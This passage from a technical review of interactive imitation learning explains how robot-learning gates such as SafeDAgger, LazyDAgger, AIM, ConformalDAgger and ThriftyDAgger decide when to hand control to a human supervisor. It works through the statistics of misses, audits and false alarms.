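A discrepancy classifier predicts the errors of one particular learner. Retraining changes that learner's commands for nearly every image, even images with little relation to the new data, because the same network weights produce all the commands. After retraining, the classifier's labels still describe the previous version of the learner, which no longer drives the car.

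Suppose the tolerance allows a steering difference of 0.05, as in Zhang and Cho's simulator. If the supervisor steered at 0.10 on a recorded bend and the old learner output 0.17, the label is 1. If the retrained learner outputs 0.12, the label should change to 0. On a straight stretch where the supervisor steered at 0, retraining may have moved the learner's output from 0.01 to 0.07, so the label should change from 0 to 1. A classifier trained on the old labels would tend to raise a false alarm on the bend and miss the error on the straight.

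### Relabelling stored images

Relabeling takes none of the supervisor's time if the program has stored the supervisor's commands and can compare them with the new learner's. In SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho relabel all the stored data in every round, after the learner has trained. The classifier should then be retrained before the car drives again, even if no label has changed, because it takes the learner's internal features as input, and retraining the learner can change those too.

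Labels that record failures are much harder to update than labels defined by disagreement. With a detector like Podolinsky and colleagues', which learns from annotated runs, someone would have to run the robot again and mark the new failures whenever the policy changed substantially.

But relabelling only updates the labels of stored images. A new learner makes new mistakes and ends up in new places, so the classifier needs examples from those places too.

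### What a falling alarm rate can mean

If the tolerance stays fixed, the share of images labelled 1 should fall as the learner improves, so new examples of disagreement take longer to collect. At 30 images a second, collecting 30,000 flagged images takes about 2.8 hours of driving if the gate flags 10% of images, and about 14 hours if it flags 2%.

A falling alarm rate doesn't prove that the learner has improved, because a classifier that has become worse at spotting errors also raises fewer alarms. Suppose the learner is outside tolerance in 10% of states, and the classifier catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. The alarm sounds in 12.5% of states. After retraining, the rate is 6.5%. Either of these changes would explain it exactly:

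| | Learner outside tolerance | Disagreements caught | False alarms in other states | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| The learner improved | 2% | 80% | 5% | 6.5% |
| The classifier got worse | 10% | 20% | 5% | 6.5% |

The robot misses a disagreement in 0.4% of states in the middle row and 8% in the bottom row. Zhang and Cho could rule out the worst explanation because their final learner also drove well with the gate off. Running that test on a real road would defeat the gate's purpose.

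### Labels that exist only after an alarm

The program cannot use its own log to tell these cases apart, because the log holds the supervisor's command only for states in which the gate raised an alarm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A bank that rejects applicants who would have repaid therefore gets no data showing its mistake.

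Consider 1,000 steps of driving in which the learner is outside tolerance at 100. The gate flags 80 of these and 50 harmless steps.

| | Learner outside tolerance | Learner within tolerance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| **No alarm** | 20 | 850 | 870 |

The log contains the 130 labels in the top row but none of the 20 misses. Every disagreement in the log triggered an alarm, so the measured miss rate is zero, while the true rate is 20%. The log does correctly show that 50 of the 130 alarms, or 38%, were unnecessary.

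The log is also a poor sample to train on, because disagreements make up 62% of it but only 10% of the driving. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that training on the labelled cases alone introduces selection bias, which standard methods can correct if the data record everything that influenced the selection. A robot can record all of this, since a program makes the selection, but these methods still can't correct for the states below a gate's fixed cut-off. They work by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are rarely labelled, and the gate never labels any state below its cut-off.

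A miss can therefore persist through many rounds of retraining. Suppose the learner steers 0.08 too far to the left at motorway exits and the classifier raises no alarm there. The next round of data contains no exits, so neither model gets an example that would correct it, and the error persists. The cycle breaks if the error soon leads to a state that triggers an alarm. LazyDAgger records slightly more data than SafeDAgger in such cases, because its supervisor keeps control until the learner's action agrees with the supervisor's, and so labels some states that the classifier would not have flagged. However, all of those states come shortly after an alarm.

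### Auditing steps without an alarm

The direct remedy is to ask the supervisor about a random sample of the unflagged steps as well, as ASkDAgger does with its random requests. If the program audits 2% of the 870 unflagged steps in the example, it checks about 17 steps with the supervisor and finds 0.4 misses on average. About two times in three, it finds none. If it finds exactly one, the natural estimate is 1/0.02, or 50 misses, which gives a miss rate of 50/130, or 38%. After 1,000 steps, the estimate is usually 0% and sometimes 38%, and neither is close to the true 20%.

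Longer runs make the estimate more precise. Over 50,000 steps, about 28 minutes of driving, the same audit would find around 20 misses, and the estimated miss rate would typically be between 16% and 23%. This range assumes that misses occur independently, and the estimate is less precise if they come in bursts of neighbouring images. The learner also has to stay the same during the run, so an engineer who retrains it every few minutes never gets a good estimate for any one version.

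Audits are little trouble for a supervisor that is a program, but a person has to stop other work for each one. If a switch takes as long as five actions, LazyDAgger's formula gives seventeen isolated audits, with 34 switches and 17 actions, a burden of 34 × 5 + 17 = 187. If the 130 flagged steps form 13 interventions of ten steps each, their burden is 26 × 5 + 130 = 260. The audits would then be nearly three-quarters as burdensome as the interventions and produce about an eighth as many labels. Auditing a few longer stretches would save switches, but neighbouring images show almost the same scene, so the engineer would learn less from each extra label. A person could also label recorded images afterwards, which would avoid the interruptions, but they would then be steering without feedback, the condition that made people's labels unreliable in DAgger.

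An engineer might prefer to audit steps where the classifier's output is just below the cut-off. Suppose 200 of the unflagged steps are in this borderline group and contain 15 of the misses, while the other 670 contain 5. Auditing 5% of the borderline steps and 1% of the others takes about the same 17 queries but finds 0.8 misses on average, twice as many as before. The extra misses are useful for training, but the estimate of the miss rate improves much less. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls only from about 31 to 28, because each miss found among the other steps now counts as 100 in the estimate. The audit rate for those steps still needs to stay above zero, since they include the classifier's most confident misses.

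*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) analyses random audits mathematically. At each step, the program either outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one, or requests the right label and outputs nothing. It gets no feedback on the sets it outputs. From each label it requests, it calculates how every possible threshold would have performed at that step, and it gradually shifts towards the thresholds that perform well.

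They recommend a query rate of T^(−1/3) for a run of T steps, which is 10% for 1,000 steps and 1% for a million. If β is the coverage setting that the user chooses and M the number of thresholds under comparison, the expected share of steps with a correct set is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

With six thresholds, the term after the minus sign is 0.37 for 1,000 steps and 0.037 for a million, so a short run gives almost no assurance. At 30 steps a second, a million steps take a little over nine hours of driving and about 10,000 queries.

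Skalse and colleagues also prove that, in their worst-case setting, using the input and the history to choose when to query cannot improve these guarantees over a fixed random rate. They accept that choosing this way may help when the data have an exploitable pattern, as in the borderline example. Their proofs require the sequence of inputs to be fixed in advance and the underlying classifier to stay the same. Neither condition holds for a robot, because its actions determine what it sees next and its models change with retraining. The theory is better evidence for keeping some audits random than for any particular rate.

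### Scoring the action as well as the state

Cai and colleagues' Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) is a method for keeping the gate up to date during training. The gate assigns a score Q(x, a) to a state x and the action a that the learner proposes there. A high score means that the supervisor would probably step in if the robot took that action.

Both kinds of label come from states in which the supervisor has acted. The supervisor's own action S(x) gets a target of −1. The learner's action L(x) gets a target of +1 if its squared distance from S(x) is greater than a tolerance ε, and no target otherwise. Training minimises the average of

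(Q(x, S(x)) + 1)² + f · (Q(x, L(x)) − 1)²

where f is 1 if the learner's action is outside tolerance and 0 if it is not. The program recomputes L(x) with the current learner each time, so relabelling is part of training. The gate can also react to a change in the learner before it has had any further training. If the learner used to steer at 0.17 on a bend and now steers at 0.11, close to the supervisor's 0.10, the program looks up the score for a different action, which should be lower. An ordinary discrepancy classifier with frozen features would give the same image the same output as before.

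These labels still cover only states where the supervisor acted. AIM extends the scores to the rest with a temporal-difference term, a standard tool of reinforcement learning that ties each state's score to the score of the state that follows:

Q(x, a) ≈ 0.99 · max Q(x′, a′)

Here x′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The formula applies to all recorded steps, including those where the robot drove alone. If a chain of unlabelled states leads to one with a score of +1, the state 30 steps earlier gets about 0.74 and the one 100 steps earlier about 0.37, so the gate can raise an alarm before the learner and supervisor disagree. As written, the formula is pessimistic because the maximum picks the next action most likely to need a takeover rather than the one the learner would choose.

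The temporal-difference term doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, because it propagates existing information about disagreement without adding new supervisor actions. Whatever the supervisor would have done, a miss gets a high score if it soon leads to a known trouble spot and a low score if it leads back to ordinary driving.

Much like ThriftyDAgger, AIM uses a moving quantile as its alarm cut-off. AIM sets it so that 5% of the recorded autonomous states score above it. Cai and colleagues say that requests fall as the learner improves, without a hand-tuned schedule. But the share of recorded states above the cut-off stays at 5% however good the learner is, so requests on the road can fall below that rate only if the states the robot now meets score lower than the recorded ones. This presumably happened on their demonstration road, which had traffic cones and a roadblock. After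 2,000 training steps the learner asked for help only near these obstacles, and after 4,000 it did not ask at all.

### How AIM performed

Cai and colleagues tested AIM in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and in MiniGrid, where an agent must navigate several rooms and open the doors. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the supervisor's attention. In MetaDrive, the learners then drove alone on 50 maps they had not trained on. The table shows the share of attempts that reached the goal, averaged over five training runs.

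| | MetaDrive success | MetaDrive supervisor actions | MiniGrid success | MiniGrid supervisor actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.82 | 1,900 | 0.63 | 400 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 | 2,000 | 0.42 | 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.60 | 2,000 | 0.38 | 2,000 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.61 | 900 | 0.20 | 200 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.33 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 |
| The supervisor itself | 0.84 | – | 0.78 | – |

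In MetaDrive, AIM's learner nearly matched its supervisor, and its lead over the other methods is much larger than the variation between training runs. HG-DAgger's supervisor watches all the time, and Cai and colleagues counted the watching towards the 2,000 steps, so HG-DAgger has fewer supervisor actions. This is a fair way to count a person's effort, but it left HG-DAgger's learner with less than half as much data as AIM's.

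When Cai and colleagues removed the temporal-difference term, success in MetaDrive fell to 0.57, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. Without that term, their method is close to a discrepancy classifier that also takes the proposed action as input and retrains continually. Frequent relabelling was therefore not enough to beat the older gates in this test, and the advantage depended on looking ahead. Cai and colleagues report no spread for this version and did not test SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger, so the comparison with an ordinary discrepancy classifier is indirect.

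The supervisors in all these tests were neural networks. The one in MetaDrive had trained for 20 million steps and responded immediately and without fatigue. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments with people and assume the supervisor behaves correctly. Their results show that AIM needs fewer supervisor actions, but don't measure how hard it would be for a person to supply them. The supervisor was in control for 24% of AIM's training steps in MetaDrive, although the quantile allowed only 5% of states to trigger a request.

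### When the supervisor changes

Relabelling assumes that the stored commands are still correct, but people change how they work. An operator who used to put a cup at one end of a table may start putting it at the other end because it is easier to reach. A learner that has mastered the old habit still matches every stored command, so the relabelling program marks every state as safe and the classifier learns to raise no alarm. The robot then never hands over control, so the operator's new habit is never recorded in the log.

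*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConformalDAgger, which is designed to detect such changes while the robot is working. It puts an interval around each component of the learner's action, for example from 0.03 below the proposed position to 0.05 above it. Whenever the supervisor supplies an action, the program widens the interval if the action falls outside it and narrows it slightly if the action falls inside. When the intervals become too wide overall, the robot requests help.

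The rule for adjusting the width is called intermittent quantile tracking. If q is the width on one side of the proposed action, then after each step

new q = q + (γ/p) · (err − α) · obs

Here obs is 1 if the supervisor supplied an action and 0 if not, and err is 1 if that action was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside. The error rate the user accepts is α, the step size is γ, and the probability that the supervisor supplies an action at that step is p. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, an action outside the interval widens it by 0.045 and one inside narrows it by 0.005. Nine actions inside therefore cancel one outside, so the width settles where about 10% of the supervisor's actions fall outside. The width doesn't change when the supervisor supplies no action.

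Dividing by p makes up for the missing labels. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) identifies this correction as inverse probability weighting, which survey statisticians use when some people don't respond. If the supervisor answers at one step in five, each answer counts five times.

The width of ConformalDAgger's prediction interval depends on recent errors, not on the current image, so the method cannot detect a difficult bend before the robot reaches it. A discrepancy classifier can, but it is slow to detect a change in the supervisor, so the two methods would complement each other.

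### What the guarantee assumes

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the share of supervisor actions outside the interval can stray from α. When γ is constant, it simplifies to

|error rate − α| ≤ (B/γ + 1/p) / T

where B is the largest possible error, p the smallest probability of a label at any step, and T the number of steps. If B is 0.1 and γ and p are as before, the limit is 7.5 percentage points after 200 steps and 1.5 after 1,000. If labels arrive at only 2% of steps, it is 30 points after 200 steps. ConformalDAgger resets its widths at the start of every deployment episode, and an episode in the simulated test lasted at most 200 steps, so the long-run guarantee has little time to take effect. Zhao and colleagues themselves point out that real deployments are finite.

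*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) guarantees coverage only in expectation, because the proof averages over which labels arrive. A single run can therefore miss that coverage.

The program also needs the value of p, which must never be zero. If labels came only from the robot's own requests, p would be zero whenever the interval was narrow, and the interval would stay narrow however much the supervisor had changed. ConformalDAgger avoids this by assuming that the supervisor also steps in at random some of the time, and these random interventions serve as audits.

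Given what the robot observes, the chance that a label arrives must not depend on whether the robot is wrong. This is the hardest condition for people to satisfy, because someone watching a robot intervenes when it is about to make a mistake. Suppose the supervisor steps in at 50% of the steps where their action would be outside the interval and at 10% of the others, while the program assumes the same p throughout. With α at 0.1, the intervals would settle at a width that only about 2% of the supervisor's actions fall outside. This is much too wide, so the robot would ask for help more often than it should. A supervisor whose attention lapses at difficult moments would make the intervals too narrow.

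### A cup and a whiteboard

In a simulated test, a robot learned from ten demonstrations to carry a cup to a goal, then worked through 15 episodes and was retrained after each. The supervisor, a program, moved the goal in one episode and also stepped in at random at 20% of steps throughout. When the goal moved, the supervisor's share of the steps rose to about 60% under ConformalDAgger, compared with about 30% under EnsembleDAgger, and ConformalDAgger's learner learned the new goal faster. SafeDAgger also reacted less, while LazyDAgger needed more interventions than ConformalDAgger. All the methods performed about equally well when the supervisor did not change, and also when only the robot's starting position changed.

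The result depends partly on the thresholds, which Zhao and colleagues chose so that every method rarely requested help before the change. With a much lower threshold, EnsembleDAgger also detected the change, but both it and ConformalDAgger requested help 70 to 80% of the time from the first episode.

The trials on a real robot did involve a person. An arm with seven joints had to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard with a sponge. The operator used a virtual-reality controller to give 50 demonstrations of wiping straight along the line, and the robot's policy learned to output 16 future positions at a time. During the later trials, the operator either kept wiping straight or switched to a zigzag. The robot performed the task 25 times before retraining.

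When the operator wiped in straight lines, variation in their movements widened the intervals a little, but not enough to trigger a request in the episode Zhao and colleagues illustrate. After the switch to a zigzag, the intervals grew until the robot asked for help about halfway through the wipe. Across the trials, ConformalDAgger's requests rose markedly after the switch, while SafeDAgger's and EnsembleDAgger's rose only slightly. LazyDAgger asked for help in a similar pattern, but not in every episode. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy made the most distinct zigzag. Zhao and colleagues judged this by looking at the paths and give no success rate for the cleaning.

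The interface prompted the operator to intervene at random 20% of the time, rather than letting them choose when, so the assumption about label arrival held by design. The trials show that the method can detect a change of strategy when a person reliably answers random prompts, but not how well it would work with people who step in when they see a problem.

After the robot detects a change, it must still stop learning from the old commands. A learner trained on straight and zigzag wipes together might produce something in between, and a program that relabelled the old images would count correct zigzags as disagreements. Zhao and colleagues kept only the most recent examples, 300 in the simulated test and 6,000 on the real robot. This also discards examples that were still valid, including rare ones that may not recur for a long time. And because the method treats the supervisor's latest actions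 as correct, it can't distinguish an operator who has become tired or careless from one who has found a better way to work, and the robot would learn from both.

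## Misses: when the robot keeps control and should not

A robot with a discrepancy classifier can end up in danger in two ways. The classifier may miss, predicting that the learner's action is within tolerance of the supervisor's when it is not. Or it may correctly predict that the two actions are close, but the learner's action may still be unsafe because the state allows very little error or because small errors add up over many steps. Better training can reduce misses, but even a perfect classifier would not trigger a handover in the second case.

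### Missed requests in the cloth trials

Hoque and colleagues' cloth-folding trials are a rare direct record of misses. The researchers sorted the failed trials by cause, and one cause was that the robot did not request help although the true discrepancy was high. Two of the ten trials with LazyDAgger's rule failed this way, as did three of the ten with SafeDAgger's. Both rules call the supervisor in the same way, so it is reasonable to pool their results, which gives five failures in 20 trials, or 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 49%.

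The classifier was trained on only about 125 demonstrated actions, each copied ten times with small changes to the image, but it still seems to have caught many errors. Without a gate, seven of ten trials ended because the robot reached for a point well off the fabric, often after the cloth had fallen into a shape unlike any in the training data. With a gate, no trial was recorded as ending that way, although some of the five missed requests may be the same mistake listed under another cause.

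These figures are per trial, so they don't give a miss rate, which is measured per decision. The robot made 155 moves on its own in the 20 gated trials, but Hoque and colleagues don't report how many were outside tolerance.

### Why a few unfamiliar states can cause most misses

The learner is most likely to be wrong in states that its training data barely cover, and the classifier is least reliable there too. A small part of the driving can therefore produce most of the misses. Suppose a car passes through 10,000 states with these properties:

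| | Familiar states | Unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 9,800 | 200 |
| Learner outside tolerance | 2% | 60% |
| Disagreements the classifier catches | 90% | 30% |
| Misses | about 20 | 84 |

Unfamiliar states make up 2% of the driving and cause about 80% of the misses. An engineer who tested the classifier only on familiar roads would measure a miss rate of 10%, but the rate over all the driving is 33%.

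### Checking for doubt

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer proposed a second check that looks for unfamiliar states directly. Their first version, DropoutDAgger, runs the learner many times on the same observation, each time with a small random share of the network's units switched off (5% in the main tests). The outputs stay close together if the training data cover the state well, and scatter if they don't. The learner may act only if

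(share of outputs within τ of the supervisor's action) ≥ p

and the robot then executes the average output. Suppose the supervisor would steer at 0.10, τ allows a difference of 0.05, and p is 0.6. If 80 of 100 outputs lie between 0.05 and 0.15, the learner steers. If the outputs are spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.4, only about 17 of them are close enough, so the supervisor steers. The average is 0.10 in this case as well, so a rule that compared only the average with the supervisor's command would have let the learner act.

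On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the learner and supervisor together scored about as well under this rule as the supervisor did alone, while a fixed tolerance on the true discrepancy lowered the score. Menda and colleagues got the same result when they added noise to the learner's observations. In another test, a simulated car had to leave a room using noisy distance readings. The fixed tolerance also kept the joint score high in this test, but it trained a weaker learner. "Safety" in both tests is measured by the average score over 50 episodes, which only indirectly shows whether the robot avoids accidents.

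In EnsembleDAgger, Menda and colleagues replaced the random switching-off with several separately trained copies of the learner. The learner acts only if both of these hold:

‖L̄(x) − S(x)‖² ≤ τ  and  Var(x) ≤ χ

Here L̄(x) is the average of the copies' actions, Var(x) is their variance, and χ (chi) is a limit that the engineer chooses. The variance condition is the doubt rule. A robot can apply it while the supervisor is busy elsewhere, because it doesn't need the supervisor's action. The discrepancy condition requires either the supervisor's action or a classifier to predict the result.

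### How a perfect discrepancy rule can fail

Menda and colleagues used the true discrepancy in their experiments, so classifier errors did not affect the results. Their second experiment with the upside-down pendulum gives their clearest evidence that an action can be unsafe even when the discrepancy is small. They fixed the limits in advance and repeated the experiment 30 times for each rule, with six training rounds per repetition and one run of the pendulum per round. A run counted as a failure if the pendulum reached a state from which the supervisor could no longer bring it upright. The doubt rule, with χ at 0.001, had no failures. The discrepancy rule had some at a τ of 0.1 and fewer at 0.05, but the stricter value also slowed the learner's progress.

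Each of these failures must have begun with an action that the rule counted as safe. The supervisor took over whenever the discrepancy exceeded τ, and it could always recover the pendulum if recovery was still possible. So only the learner could have pushed the pendulum into an unrecoverable state, with a torque within tolerance. Because the motor's torque is limited, a slightly weak push can make recovery impossible when the pendulum is already close to such a state.

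The tolerances in this experiment were loose. On a torque scale from −1 to 1, a τ of 0.05 allows an error of 0.22 and a τ of 0.1 allows 0.32, whereas Zhang and Cho allowed an error of 0.05 for steering. A much smaller τ might have prevented the failures, though it would probably have impaired learning further. The doubt rule also let the learner act in far fewer states, which may explain some of its safety. It still trained the better learner. In the earlier pendulum experiment, it let the learner move the pendulum to the edge of the states covered by the existing data and then handed over, so the supervisor's next actions covered states just beyond them. The discrepancy rule rarely let the learner move far from the supervisor's path.

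HalfCheetah has no defined failure state, so Menda and colleagues used the joint score as a substitute. The direct evidence about failures therefore comes from a system with only two state variables.

### Familiar but narrow passages

The doubt rule protects a robot only if the risky states are also unfamiliar, and Menda and colleagues concede that this is not the case at bottlenecks. A delivery robot might go through the same doorway every day with three centimetres to spare on each side. The recordings contain hundreds of passes, so the copies propose nearly the same action, and their average is close to the supervisor's. Both conditions of EnsembleDAgger are met, so the robot keeps control, but the remaining error may still be enough to make it hit the door frame. Hoque and colleagues give two other examples, moving a spoon close to someone's mouth and putting an object on a shelf without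 disturbing its neighbours. Such states are familiar to the robot but need more precision than most.

Agreement between the copies is also weak evidence that they are right, because they all learn from the same supervisor and can share an error. If ten copies all steer at 0.17 on a bend where the supervisor would steer at 0.10, the variance is zero. Cai and colleagues object that gates based on variance request little help in frequently visited states, even if the robot acts differently from the supervisor there. In their example, variance failed to reveal the hazard when the car in front swerved suddenly. EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy condition would catch a shared error larger than τ, but it needs the supervisor's action, which a robot working alone doesn't have.

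### Small errors that add up

A difference between the robot's command and the supervisor's that is harmless in free space can spoil a grasp. A series of errors can also do harm even when each one is acceptable by itself. Suppose a robot has to balance a pole whose lean doubles every five steps unless corrected. The supervisor corrects in proportion to the lean, but the learned policy does not respond to it. At a lean of 0.1 degrees, their commands are almost the same. After 25 steps, the lean is 3.2 degrees and the commands differ by 32 times as much. If the difference exceeds the tolerance only at this point, but the motor can't recover from a lean of more than 3 degrees, even a classifier that always detects when the tolerance is exceeded will hand over control too late.

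*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) measures a learner's error as its average distance from the supervisor's actions along the supervisor's own route. It shows that in some tasks, the learner's error when it acts alone is larger than this by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if both the supervisor and the learner are simple. This is consistent with the T²ε limit for behaviour cloning, where ε is the probability of making any error at all. A learner that outputs a continuous steering angle hardly ever matches its supervisor exactly, so its ε would be close to 1 and the limit would be too loose to be useful.

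The exponential result proves only that such worst-case tasks exist. In many tasks, small errors correct themselves. Suppose both the supervisor and the learner steer back towards the middle of the lane by 0.1 for every metre the car is off centre, but the learner adds a constant error of 0.04. The car settles 40 centimetres from the middle, where the learner's correction and its error cancel out. With a tolerance of 0.05, the gate never raises an alarm. The offset does no harm in a wide lane, but it could cause a collision beside a parked lorry.

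### Estimating whether the task will succeed

ThriftyDAgger's risk score, one minus the estimated chance Q of reaching the goal, is meant for such cases. The program trains Q backwards from the goal. A recorded state that is in the goal set has a target of 1, and any other state has the target

γ · Q(next state, the learner's next action)

where γ is the discount factor. The value of 1 at the goal spreads back along the recorded paths that lead there. If the robot often drops an object after gripping it at a certain angle, few of the paths from that grip reach the goal, so Q should be low and the risk high, however familiar the grip is. Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999, so distance from the goal has little effect on the score. A robot that is certain to succeed after 175 steps still has a Q of about 0.98.

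A model that has seen only successes can't learn what leads to failure. ThriftyDAgger therefore has the learner periodically attempt the task alone, ten times after every 2,000 steps in one simulated task. These attempts are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot they carry the risk that the gate is supposed to prevent. When Hoque and colleagues trained a real surgical robot to thread a cable around four pegs, they used a separate program, which did not depend on any learned score, to keep the robot at least a centimetre from the centre of each peg.

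Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, use the worst moment ahead instead of the chance of success. Their score is

Q(s, a) = min( h(s, a), γ · Q(s′, a′) )

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The function h runs from −1 to 1 and combines three checks: whether the robot can see the object, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. If h would be 0.6, then 0.4, then −0.2 along the robot's path, Q is already slightly below zero at the start, so one bad moment ahead is enough for a warning. When Q approaches zero, the program adjusts the robot's action itself and doesn't call a supervisor.

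Ahmed and Begum built a simulated copy of the robot's workspace to collect examples of failure safely. They ran about 500 attempts per task in it, and roughly 40% failed. They claim the resulting assurance only for conditions the simulation covers, such as objects that move by up to 5 centimetres or turn by up to 30 degrees.

### Putting a ring on a peg

Hoque and colleagues compared the gates on a simulated arm that has to pick up a ring from a random position and put it over a fixed peg. Both actions need precision. Each method started with 30 human demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps, with a person giving corrections through a keyboard. The researchers then tested each learner in 100 attempts alone and 20 with help available. The last column shows the share of all steps in those 20 attempts that the person controlled.

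| | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 | Interventions in the 20 attempts | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 81 | 18% |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 30 | 11% |
| HG-DAgger, where the person decides | 57 | 20 | 23 | 14% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 27 | 20% |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk score | 49 | 18 | 30 | 10% |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty score | 49 | 12 | 12 | 6% |

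LazyDAgger's gate made little difference here. Its learner succeeded in 48% of attempts without help and 55% with it, so nine of the 20 attempts failed even though a person was ready to step in. SafeDAgger had a much weaker learner, but its gate raised the success rate from 24% to 85%, probably because its tolerance was about half of LazyDAgger's (0.008 against 0.015) and it called the person nearly three times as often. LazyDAgger requires fewer context switches, but in this task that may have led to more misses. Hoque and colleagues don't give the causes of the failed attempts, so some may have failed because control returned to the robot too early.

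ThriftyDAgger's 20 out of 20 is clearly better than LazyDAgger's 11. If the two gates were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about once in 800 comparisons. The difference from SafeDAgger's 17 is much less certain, since chance would produce one at least that large about 23% of the time. ThriftyDAgger also relied more on the person than LazyDAgger did. It requested help about as often, but its interventions averaged 16 steps instead of 10.

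Hoque and colleagues conclude that both novelty and risk are critical, because success without help fell from 73 to 49 when they removed either one. But the person also supplied fewer actions during training to the reduced versions, 2,555 without novelty and 936 without risk, compared with 4,153 for the full version. The learner may have done worse because it had fewer corrections, regardless of which states they came from.

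The evidence from this task suggests that the novelty score matters more than the risk score for catching failures when help is available. Removing the novelty score reduced successes from 20 to 12, while removing the risk score reduced them only to 18, which could easily be chance. A harder task, stacking one block on another, gives stronger evidence for the risk score. During training, with a person available, the full version succeeded in 111 of 120 attempts (93%), compared with 47 of 79 (59%) without the risk score and 23 of 69 (33%) without the novelty score. The learner was still changing during these attempts, so weaker learners probably account for part of the difference.

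*Reward-DAgger* later tested ThriftyDAgger's two scores against other gates on four simulated tasks. Its own gate uses a general-purpose model to estimate the robot's progress from camera images, and raises an alarm if progress drops sharply or stops. At its best settings, this gate had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on every task, higher than any other method in the comparison. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed attempts that trigger an alarm and the share of successful attempts that don't. If both shares are equal, 0.96 means the gate misses 4% of failed attempts.

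A per-attempt miss rate counts a failed attempt as caught if an alarm sounds at any point, even after the robot has dropped the object. This differs from the miss rate of a discrepancy classifier. *Reward-DAgger* reports the time of the alarm separately because a late alarm still counts as a catch. An alarm during the fall is useful for collecting corrections, but it comes too late to prevent damage if the drop itself causes it.

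### How many tests a low miss rate needs

Suppose an engineer tests a classifier on n disagreements and it catches them all. If its true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A classifier that misses 1% of disagreements has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, of missing none in a test of 300. A classifier with a higher miss rate would pass less often, so if one passes, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is no higher than about 1%. When there are no misses in n disagreements, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 disagreements. If the classifier misses one, the engineer needs about 470 for the 1% limit.

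The number n counts disagreements, and steps where the learner was within tolerance add nothing to it. Successive camera images are also far from independent. A car that takes two seconds to go round a bend records 60 images of it, and a classifier that misses the first will probably miss most of the others. If every bend gives in effect one independent result, the same 300 images can support very different conclusions:

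| What the 300 images show | Independent results | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 different bends, one image each | 300 | 1% |
| 30 bends, ten images each | 30 | 10% |
| 5 bends, 60 images each | 5 | 45% |

If the learner and supervisor disagree in a new situation every two minutes, collecting 300 such situations takes ten hours of driving. The supervisor has to supply commands for comparison throughout, because a log of alarms contains no misses. The limit applies only to the kinds of road in the test and to one version of the learner and classifier, so strictly the engineer has to repeat the test after retraining.

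Even a miss rate of 1% may be too high. If each car meets 30 such situations an hour, it will have about one miss every three hours, and a fleet of 100 will have about 30 an hour. Most of these misses may be harmless, but testing the classifier can't establish that. Such a test also leaves out accidents that result from actions within tolerance. To find those, engineers have to count failures of the whole system, and the samples so far are small. The pendulum experiment's 30 repetitions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%, and ThriftyDAgger's 20 successes in 20 attempts with a rate of up to 14%.

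## False alarms and what they cost people

Even a fairly accurate discrepancy classifier can raise mostly false alarms, because the learner is within tolerance most of the time.

Suppose the learner is outside tolerance at 2% of steps. The classifier catches 90% of these and correctly stays silent at 95% of the others. In 10,000 steps there are 200 disagreements, and 180 of them trigger an alarm. So do 490 of the 9,800 harmless steps. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or 27%, are correct. In general,

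share of alarms that are correct = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of steps outside tolerance, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false-alarm rate on the other steps. With s and f fixed, the share falls as the learner improves:

| Learner outside tolerance | Correct alarms in 10,000 steps | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
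| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 45 | about 498 | 8% |

A supervisor who learned to trust the alarm early in training will later find that most alarms are false, even though the classifier is as accurate as before, because the learner is outside tolerance less often. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate on steps within tolerance has to be about 1.8% when the learner is outside tolerance at 2% of steps, and about 0.45% when it is outside at 0.5%.

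The supervisor may also find some alarms pointless even when they aren't false. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms, where the emergency does not occur, from nuisance alarms, which annoy people because they are raised without regard to context. An alarm about a gripper's harmless detour through empty space is correct according to the classifier's labels but a nuisance to the supervisor.

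### Alarms per minute

A robot that makes 30 decisions a second makes 1,800 a minute. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe steps and its errors are independent, it raises about 18 false alarms a minute, or one every 3.3 seconds, which is too often for anyone to do other work.

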